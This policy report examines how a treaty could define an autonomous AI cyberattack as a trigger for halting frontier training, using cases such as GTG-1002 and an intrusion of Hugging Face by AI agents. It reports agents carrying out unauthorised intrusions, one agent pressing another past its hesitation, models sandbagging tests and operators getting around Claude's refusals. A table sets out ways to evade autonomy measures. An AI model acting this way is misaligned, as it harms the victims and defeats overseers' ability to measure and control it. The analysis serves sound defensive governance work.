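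Some companies can gather evidence from both the victim of an attack and the AI model involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's incident response work for victims, on activity involving its Gemini models and on its own research. If an investigator has logs from both the victim's network and the model, and commands keep arriving on the network while the model's log shows no activity, something other than that model is sending them. The provider's record is therefore incomplete, though the comparison doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a script or another model.

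Code recovered from an attacker has a different weakness. Otto reports Google's finding that a system called exploit_agent ran attacks from start to finish with no human in the loop. The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. It combines frontier models with models on the attackers' own machines. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

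The code shows that the attackers built the system to run unattended, and the victim data suggests that they used it. Neither proves that nobody intervened in a particular intrusion. One configuration file contained an instruction to enter API keys there "rather than in a chat", in Otto's paraphrase. Entering keys is preparation, so it does not count as direction, but the instruction suggests that the operators also had a chat through which they could have directed the agents. Google may have logs that show whether anyone intervened, but Otto's account does not mention any.

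### Staying under the line

An operator who knew how a treaty defined autonomy could involve humans in just the way needed to keep an intrusion outside the definition. None of the reported campaigns appears to have done this, and an ordinary criminal has little reason to care whether an AI laboratory must stop training. Developers whose models might trigger a halt do have a motive, as do governments that run cyber operations and want their own AI companies to continue training.

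| Arrangement | Measure it defeats | Measure that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Someone says "yes" at every stage without reading | Number of approvals | Rerunning the attack with an automatic "yes" |
| A person signs a list of targets in advance | Whether a human named the victim | Who chose the systems inside each network |
| The operator reports one campaign as several | Any minimum size, and any "end-to-end" condition | Following each victim's intrusion from start to finish, and adding up the harm |
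| People perform many trivial steps | AI share of steps | Successful intrusions per hour of human attention |
| A person is on call for trivial repairs | "No human intervention", read strictly | Replacing the person with simple software |
| The operator credits the AI's work to ordinary scripts | AI share of the work | Human attention, and who decided to run each script |

Token approvals and extra clicks are the easiest to arrange and also the easiest to undo, because removing them leaves the outcome the same.

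A signed target list is harder to dismiss, because a human did name every victim. But a person who spent five seconds on each of 1,200 websites could approve the whole list in 100 minutes, and the AI might have drawn it up. An investigator could ask whether the person added or removed any names, but a careful operator would cross out a few. Asking who picked the machines and accounts inside a victim's network avoids this problem, because nobody can sign a list of them before the agent gets in and finds out what is there.

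Operators can split a campaign by size or by stage. If a treaty applied only to campaigns with at least 100 victims, the Cairn hacker could have described the attack as four campaigns, one for each country, with perhaps 25 victims in each. In a split by stage, one operation collects passwords and another uses them, so neither runs from start to finish. The stages may also be separate for reasons other than evasion, since criminals routinely buy and sell stolen passwords.

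Investigators should judge the human role separately for each intrusion, following the earlier rule for GTG-50020, and include whatever anyone did earlier to get into that victim's systems. They should add up the harm across all the intrusions that share an operator, so that judging each one separately doesn't make splitting easier. Proving that intrusions share an operator can be difficult. Shared instructions or servers would be good evidence, but two customers of the same criminal service might also have those in common.

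The on-call person is the subtlest of these arrangements, because an operator can create the need for help. Someone could remove an agent's ability to restart itself and then restart it by hand. Replacing the person with a timer would expose this, but it wouldn't expose an operator who withholds a fact, such as the name of the server that stores the customer records, and supplies it when the agent asks. The rerun should therefore begin by giving the agent everything the operator knew when the original run began. Any help the agent still needed would be help that required someone to look at the situation and work out an answer.

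If an autonomous system must adapt its plan, an operator could deny that an attack was autonomous by crediting the work to ordinary software. Each script is fixed, so the operator could say that nothing adapted. But if an AI writes a new script whenever the last one fails, the attack as a whole adapts. The investigator therefore has to look at the sequence of scripts and at whether the AI or a person decided to replace them. Crediting the work to software doesn't affect a measure based on human attention, because the person spends the same amount of time whether a model or a script did the rest.

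All the surviving measures need either a rerun or a reliable log, so an operator who couldn't get around the definition would probably try to distort the evidence instead.

### Claiming too much autonomy

People can also exaggerate autonomy, sometimes unintentionally. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reported a "fully automated, long-duration, self-directed cyberattack with limited human intervention". Anthropic's full report calls GTG-1002 "largely executed without human intervention". The researchers work at the US Army Cyber Institute and had no obvious reason to inflate the case. Their paraphrase changed "largely" to "fully", even though the same sentence still mentions human intervention.

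Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, interprets the same report in the opposite way. He calls the attack "hybrid" and argues that people made every strategic decision. His account of the division of labour is closer to Anthropic's, but he wrongly describes the operations as simulated and the AI as specially trained for offence. If a treaty body relied on published summaries, its decision could depend on which one it read.

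Claims to have found the "first" autonomous attack are also a poor guide. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported in September 2026 that Google had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild. By then, the Cloud Security Alliance had already called the Hugging Face intrusion the first such attack. In November, Google announced a first of its own. These statements are compatible if Google counted only deliberate attackers, or only what its own researchers had seen, but readers can't tell that from the headlines.

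Publicity is one motive for exaggerating an AI's autonomy, and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected it in Anthropic's case. The motives would change if a finding of autonomy could trigger a halt. A developer whose model might cause the halt would have good reason to find a human in the loop, and it would also hold the best records. A rival might want the opposite finding, especially if the halt applied only to the developer of the model the attackers used, but a company that was behind might welcome even a general halt. The rival could exaggerate someone else's incident or, in an extreme case, stage an attack with the other company's model and conceal the human help.

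Governments have a different reason to exaggerate an AI's autonomy. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, but that this responsibility is harder to prove if an AI picks targets or goes beyond its orders. Using contractors makes it harder still, since a government can describe an operation as a private firm's experiment. A state accused of an attack could admit that the agent was its own but insist that nobody told it to go that far.

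A treaty can remove much of the benefit by keeping the two questions separate. A finding that AI carried out an attack without human direction would be relevant to halting training, but it would not excuse whoever launched the agent. A government that publicly said the machine acted alone, to avoid blame, could hardly then tell inspectors that officers had supervised every stage, to avoid a halt. But its public statement should lead to a test before any halt, because otherwise a government could stop everyone's training by falsely blaming a machine.

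### Remedies and their costs

#### Testing with the human removed

The most direct remedy is to rebuild the attack in a controlled network and run it with simple software in the person's place. If the model still succeeds, it doesn't matter how many approvals the attackers had arranged. This is hard to do because a victim may not want to reveal its network's layout, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time testers have copied the network.

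Failure is also hard to interpret. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's unaided success rate is below 10 per cent, testers need 29 failures in a row (0.9^29 is about 0.047). At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on AISI's hardest network, those runs would cost about $4,900, far less than building a faithful copy of a company. But if the copy lacks the badly configured server that let the attackers in, no number of failures would show whether the model could have carried out the real intrusion unaided.

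#### Presuming autonomy

A treaty could instead presume that an AI-run intrusion was autonomous unless records showed otherwise. This presumption removes the incentive to delete logs, and it suits developers' own tests and government operations, where someone could have kept proper records. It works badly for criminal intrusions, because a developer can't produce the logs of a stranger who ran its model on private machines.

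If only one in five undocumented intrusions ran without people, the presumption would misclassify the other four. Whether that is acceptable depends on the response it triggers. Halting all frontier training because one criminal group wiped its server would be reckless. Requiring a capability test of the model within a few weeks would be proportionate, and a misclassified supervised attack would then lead only to a test.

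#### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

Fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a public formula that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. Altering the fifth entry therefore changes the fifth fingerprint and every one after it. If an outside body receives the latest fingerprint every hour, the operator can't rewrite yesterday's approvals without being caught.

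But the formula protects false entries as well as true ones. It would preserve an entry saying that someone had reviewed a proposal, even if they had spent only two seconds on it, and it can't reveal a hint that the person gave by telephone. These logs are useful for developers' tests, where outsiders can also inspect the room and the equipment. Requiring model providers to keep them for every customer would also help with some criminal cases, but it would considerably reduce privacy, because the logs would contain everyone else's conversations. Providers could limit that loss of privacy by giving the outside body only the fingerprints and keeping the contents for a limited time.

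Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals to give agents verifiable digital identities and keep auditable logs of their actions, so that others can tell whether a person or an autonomous system is behind an interaction. Such identities would partly address the problem that prompts look the same whoever wrote them. They would not help much with stolen keys, because the thief could use the identity attached to the key.

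#### Independent review

Someone other than the developer, the victim or the accused state should judge what the records mean. The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion showed that outside review is feasible. But the investigators were at OpenAI by agreement with the company. A treaty could not depend on such agreement, so a reviewer would need the right to demand records.

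That right would have to cover more than one provider. For the Cairn campaign, a reviewer would want logs from Anthropic in the United States and, if the hacker used its hosted service, from DeepSeek in China. Neither government is likely to give a foreign inspector free access to a leading AI company's customer data. A national body in each country might more realistically search its own companies' records and answer set questions, such as how many instructions came from a person and when. The reviewers would then have to trust one another's searches, and a government protecting its own operation could give a false answer.

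If training continues during the review, a developer can gain months by handing over documents slowly. But pausing training until the reviewers finish means that even a weak accusation can cause an expensive delay. A fixed deadline, after which the capability test goes ahead even if the review is unfinished, limits both problems.

### How a capability test can go wrong

A capability test avoids most of these tricks because the testers control the human role. If there are no approvals, they don't need to work out whether an approval was real. They also don't need to know who signed a target list, how many campaigns there were or which company's logs are missing. A state also gains nothing by blaming the machine, since the test concerns the model and not anyone's conduct.

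The design of the test can distort the result. A developer that wants a low score can use a poor framework, a small budget or an unrealistically difficult network. It can also test a model that is still trained to refuse such tasks, then report the refusals as inability. Someone who wants a high score can start the agent inside the network, turn off the defences or write a task description that contains half the plan. In that last case, the run itself may proceed "without human intervention", but a person has already done some of the work in the instructions.

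A developer can also cheat, less visibly, by choosing which runs to report. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten runs in a row. A developer that ran three sets of ten would have a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one set with no successes, and could publish that set and call the others practice. Testers can prevent this by registering the number of runs beforehand and publishing every result. An independent institute should run the test, with enough access to try better frameworks than the developer's own.

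Even an honest test result can soon go out of date. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that an agent's behaviour changes with its tools and surroundings, so a system that passes an assessment today may behave less safely in a different setting next month. Their point is about certifying products, but it applies equally to a treaty trigger. A model could fall below the threshold in March and exceed it in July, without further training, because someone had released a better orchestration framework. The treaty should therefore require new tests when frameworks improve noticeably, and after any real intrusion in which the model did more than its last test suggested it could.

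## Complete definitions compared on the same cases

Anyone drafting an autonomous-attack trigger has to choose a definition, and this section compares five. They were written for this comparison, not quoted from an existing treaty or company framework. The goal-only rule is close to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that covers attacks, and the unaided-test rule adapts the assisted evaluation proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

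1. No-act rule: an intrusion is autonomous if no person does anything to further it after its launch.
2. Goal-only rule: an intrusion is autonomous if people contribute nothing to it beyond setting its goal or naming its target.
3. Approval rule: an intrusion is autonomous if people contribute nothing to it beyond setting its goal, naming its target and permitting it to go on to the next stage, and give no technical help.
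4. Share rule: an intrusion is autonomous if AI carries out at least 90 per cent of its tactical steps.
5. Unaided-test rule: a model is capable of autonomous attack if it completes a specified operation on a test network, without human help, in at least 10 per cent of a fixed number of runs.

Under all five definitions, building tools that serve many intrusions counts as preparation, not as a contribution to any one of them. The 90 and 10 per cent figures are examples.

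The table shows how each rule classifies five cases based only on the human role. The laboratory case is a completed run of The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network, which the table treats as a real network.

| Case | No-act | Goal-only | Approval | Share | Unaided-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading worm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GTG-2002, extortion | No | No | No | Undetermined | Undetermined |
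| GTG-1002, espionage | No | No | Probably yes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Undetermined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| 32-step laboratory range | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes | Yes |

The worm meets three of the rules although it contains no AI. Those rules need an opening clause limiting them to AI systems that choose each step based on what the last one revealed. With that clause, every entry in the worm's row would be "no". OpenAI applies a related filter when it chooses which dangers to track. The harm must be one that people could not have caused, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. That filter would also exclude an ordinary worm, but applying it requires judging what attackers could have done in 2021, whereas testers can observe whether a system adapts.

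### The no-act rule

This definition is the clearest of the five. If the log contains one human message that helped the attack along after launch, the attack was not autonomous. Proving that an attack was autonomous is very hard, because even if the log contains no such message, someone may have helped by another route.

The rule is also easy to avoid. An operator can take an unattended attack outside the definition by adding a single approval, even if the person clicks "yes" without reading and the attack goes ahead unchanged. The rule also excludes GTG-1002 because its operators gave approvals, whether or not those approvals made any difference.

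The no-act rule produces false alarms because it leaves out everything that happens before launch. Anthropic's simulated version of the GTG-2002 instruction file includes a seven-step routine for each new network, from reconnaissance to lasting access. Suppose a criminal wrote a much longer plan, naming the machines to attack and the passwords to use, then did nothing more while an agent followed it. The rule would count the attack as autonomous, although a person had worked out how to do it.

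Even the Hugging Face intrusion is hard to classify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". But Wijk and colleagues report that further sets of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and that most agents that reached the message board during the attack joined in. If OpenAI's staff launched those agents, they added agents to the attack without knowing about it. Under a literal reading of the rule, that is a human act that furthered the intrusion. Adding "knowingly" to the rule would fix this, but investigators would then have to prove what somebody knew.

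### The goal-only rule

The intrusion in which the criminal supplies a long plan would fail the goal-only rule, because a list of machines and passwords is more than a goal or a target. The Hugging Face intrusion meets the rule, because the agents chose the victim themselves and one of them found 14 working credentials, according to OpenAI. JadePuffer would fail it, because the operator gave the agent stolen database credentials.

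This makes the laboratory range hard to classify, because the model in The Last Ones starts with access to the network. In a real intrusion, someone who gave an attacker that access would have done more than name the target, and might have done the hardest part. In a test, the access is arguably just the starting point of the exercise. The cell is undetermined until the drafters say which view they take, and the same doubt applies to the approval rule.

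The main strength of the goal-only rule is that it would wrongly count few attacks as autonomous. But it shares the no-act rule's worst fault, which is that it excludes GTG-1002 and any other attack that included a human approval. It is also harder to apply than the no-act rule, because investigators have to read the instructions and decide whether they contain advice. For example, "Get into the payroll server" names a target, but it also tells the agent where to look. An operator could easily stay outside the rule by adding unnecessary detail of this kind to every instruction.

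### The approval rule

Allowing approvals changes the result for GTG-1002, which would probably count as autonomous even though its operators stayed involved to the end. The rule permits them to choose targets and give approvals, and getting around Claude's refusals was not technical help with the intrusion.

It is unclear whether the operators gave technical help by checking Claude's claims. They did if the intrusion would have failed without their judgement of which discoveries were real, and in that case the campaign falls outside the rule. GTG-2002 more clearly falls outside the rule, at least if Anthropic's simulated summaries are accurate, because its operator supplied access details and directed the work.

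Calling an attack autonomous will seem odd when state officers authorised every stage. Much of the oddness comes from the phrase "without humans", which a treaty could replace with "without human technical help". The officers would still be responsible for the attack.

Under this rule, investigators don't have to determine whether an operator actually reviewed what they approved. Approval is allowed either way, so an operator gains nothing by adding more reviews or clicks. Investigators do need to read the messages, because counting them would not reveal a hint.

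Anyone assessing how much the approvals contributed must first check that they came from people. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows an agent's user to be another AI, so on its scale that exchange could look like supervision. A treaty that borrowed the scale would have to specify that the user is human.

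Operators would probably respond to the approval rule by giving the agent a useless hint instead of a useless click. The rule should therefore disregard any help that the intrusion did not need. Disputed cases would require rerunning the attack without that help. Even then, the rule would miss an agent that needs one short hint per intrusion, although an operator who spent a minute on each hint could support 480 intrusions in an eight-hour day.

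### The share rule

GTG-1002 is undetermined under the share rule because Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent reaches the 90 per cent threshold only at its upper end. GTG-2002 is undetermined because Anthropic published no share for it. Lowering the threshold to 80 per cent would classify GTG-1002 as autonomous, but it would also include the breach of Mexican government agencies, where a count of prompts and commands gave 83 per cent despite much closer supervision. Because 83 per cent is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002, no threshold reliably separates the two cases.

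The laboratory range case easily meets this definition. Even if the starting access counts as a human step, the model did 32 of the 33 steps, or 97 per cent. The share would be the same if the one human step were a hint without which every run failed, so the rule would wrongly count a model that could not attack alone as autonomous. It is nearly impossible to prove that a case meets the rule until someone defines what counts as a step, but simple after that. Extra clicks or scans can also shift the count in either direction.

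### The unaided-test rule

The unaided-test rule applies to the model, so it can take effect before anyone is attacked and doesn't require reconstructing a criminal's conversation with the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a full assisted evaluation that can take five rounds, with more help from the user in each. The unaided-test rule requires only the first round, in which the agent works alone.

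Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on the required success rate. On The Last Ones, AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 runs for the April version of Claude Mythos Preview. It later reported 6 in 10 for a newer version, together with 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. All three pass at 10 per cent, only the newer Mythos Preview passes at 50 per cent, and none passes at 80 per cent. Chance can also affect the result, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 10 per cent would finish at least three of ten runs about 7 per cent of the time.

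None of the three real AI-run intrusions has a published rerun with the people removed, so all three are undetermined. The Hugging Face case would be hard to classify even with full logs, because it is unclear whether its about 700 agents made one successful attempt or 700 attempts, most of which did not get in on their own. A success rate is meaningful only if the test fixes the number of agents and their budget.

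False alarms are likely if the test is easier than the real targets, as it may be on a network without active defenders. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and it recommends combining several kinds of evidence. That is sensible for a company, but in a treaty it would leave the decision to whoever weighed the evidence. A treaty should instead state a rule in advance, such as success on two of three different networks.

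A model may also perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging when the model holds back its abilities. OpenAI's framework lets the company respond by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. A treaty could copy this, but then a model might fail every run and still cause a halt because of the estimate. Without such a provision, the rule would miss a model that held back, and developers would benefit from testing badly. If an independent tester ran the tests, developers would benefit mostly from building models that can't carry out an autonomous intrusion, which is the treaty's aim.

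### Graded responses

Each rule so far has led either to a halt or to no action, but companies already grade their responses, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels. The Frontier Model Forum's table lists four levels for Microsoft, from a model that gathers public information to one that helps experts devise new attacks on hardened targets. The Forum notes that such tiers prompt action well before a risk becomes intolerable.

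Grades could also be based on the human's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and review the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. Since an attacker can rebuild the product around a model, a treaty would do better to grade how much human help the model needs. One possible scheme, also constructed for this report, has three grades.

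| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI did most of the technical work, but the intrusion needed a person's technical help | Notice: the developer reports what its model did | GTG-2002 |
| A real intrusion meets the approval rule, or the records leave this open | Inspection: an independent unaided test within weeks | GTG-1002; Hugging Face |
| The model passes the unaided-test rule | Halt | A model that finishes the chosen test often enough |

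The Hugging Face intrusion would lead to an inspection first, even though nobody directed it, because only a test can show whether the model can do something similar under known conditions. The developer could suspend the model in the meantime, as OpenAI did.

This arrangement makes evasion much less rewarding. If a halt depended on the no-act rule, adding one approval would mean no response at all. With grades, the attack would still be inspected, and testers would remove the approval. A mistaken finding also does less harm, because if the model turns out to need people, the developer has lost a few weeks of a test team's time rather than a training run.

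The objection to grades is that people would argue over every boundary between them. A single rule has one boundary, while this scheme has three, counting the one between notice and no response. Lawyers would dispute whether a hint was needed, then whether a review amounted to technical help. An inspecting body that feared a confrontation could also choose the middle grade every time. OpenAI, deciding alone, took 25 days to go from saying it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra to concluding that Astra had reached it, and rival governments would take longer to agree.

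The objection is right about the number of disputes but overstates the trouble they would cause. A developer has little reason to fight for months over whether to file a report, and a rule sending doubtful cases to inspection would end most arguments about the middle grade. The threshold for a halt would remain as contentious as before, which is a good reason to base it on a test with fixed numbers. More than three grades would probably add disputes without adding a useful response.

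### Leaving out the human role

Most of the undetermined cells disappear if the trigger doesn't depend on human involvement at all. A treaty could halt training when AI causes or could cause a certain amount of harm, when AI-run intrusions reach a certain number of victims, or when a model can break into a target of a certain difficulty. Investigators would not need to know what the attackers approved, operators would have no reason to stage approvals, and two attacks that did the same damage would lead to the same result. Several companies' thresholds already work partly this way. The Frontier Model Forum records Google DeepMind's threshold as help with high-impact attacks sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". One of Meta's thresholds concerns widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

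Harm is the most natural basis for a trigger, but also the slowest. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If all 17 organisations in GTG-2002 had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of $100 billion. The victims' other losses would add to the total, but probably not enough to close that gap. None of the AI-run intrusions in the table came near OpenAI's threshold, so none would have met a trigger based on actual harm. A trigger based on expected harm would be met sooner, but the Forum concedes that such estimates are difficult to make reliably.

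Scale is easier to measure, but it ranks the cases oddly. A threshold of 100 victims would include the low-skilled attacker who got into more than 600 firewall devices by running AI-written plans by hand, but exclude the attack on Hugging Face and GTG-1002, which had a handful of confirmed intrusions.

Difficulty is the best of the three alternatives because testers can measure it before anyone is hurt. Meta's example of a fully patched network that requires more than a password is specific enough to build. But a skilled team using an AI might break into that network this year, while the AI alone might not be able to for another two years. The claim that "the model can break in" therefore has no definite meaning until testers specify how much human help it gets, and Meta's own wording includes the condition "automated".

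The strongest reason to keep the human role in the definition is that it gives earlier warning. In its category for AI that improves itself, OpenAI distinguishes a leading indicator, such as a research agent better than any human, from a lagging one, such as a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time. Unaided success on a test network is likewise a leading indicator, and damage is a lagging one. Claude Mythos Preview finished the test network The Last Ones in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the leading indicator came first, as a treaty body would want. The three-month gap doesn't measure how much warning to expect, because the models came from different companies and the attacks were unlike each other.

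Measuring an AI's autonomy does not detect the danger from an expert team that directs it closely. A treaty meant to cover that danger needs a separate threshold for how much an AI helps skilled attackers, measured in its own controlled trials. Broadening "autonomous" to include closely directed intrusions would restore the vagueness that the definitions were meant to remove.
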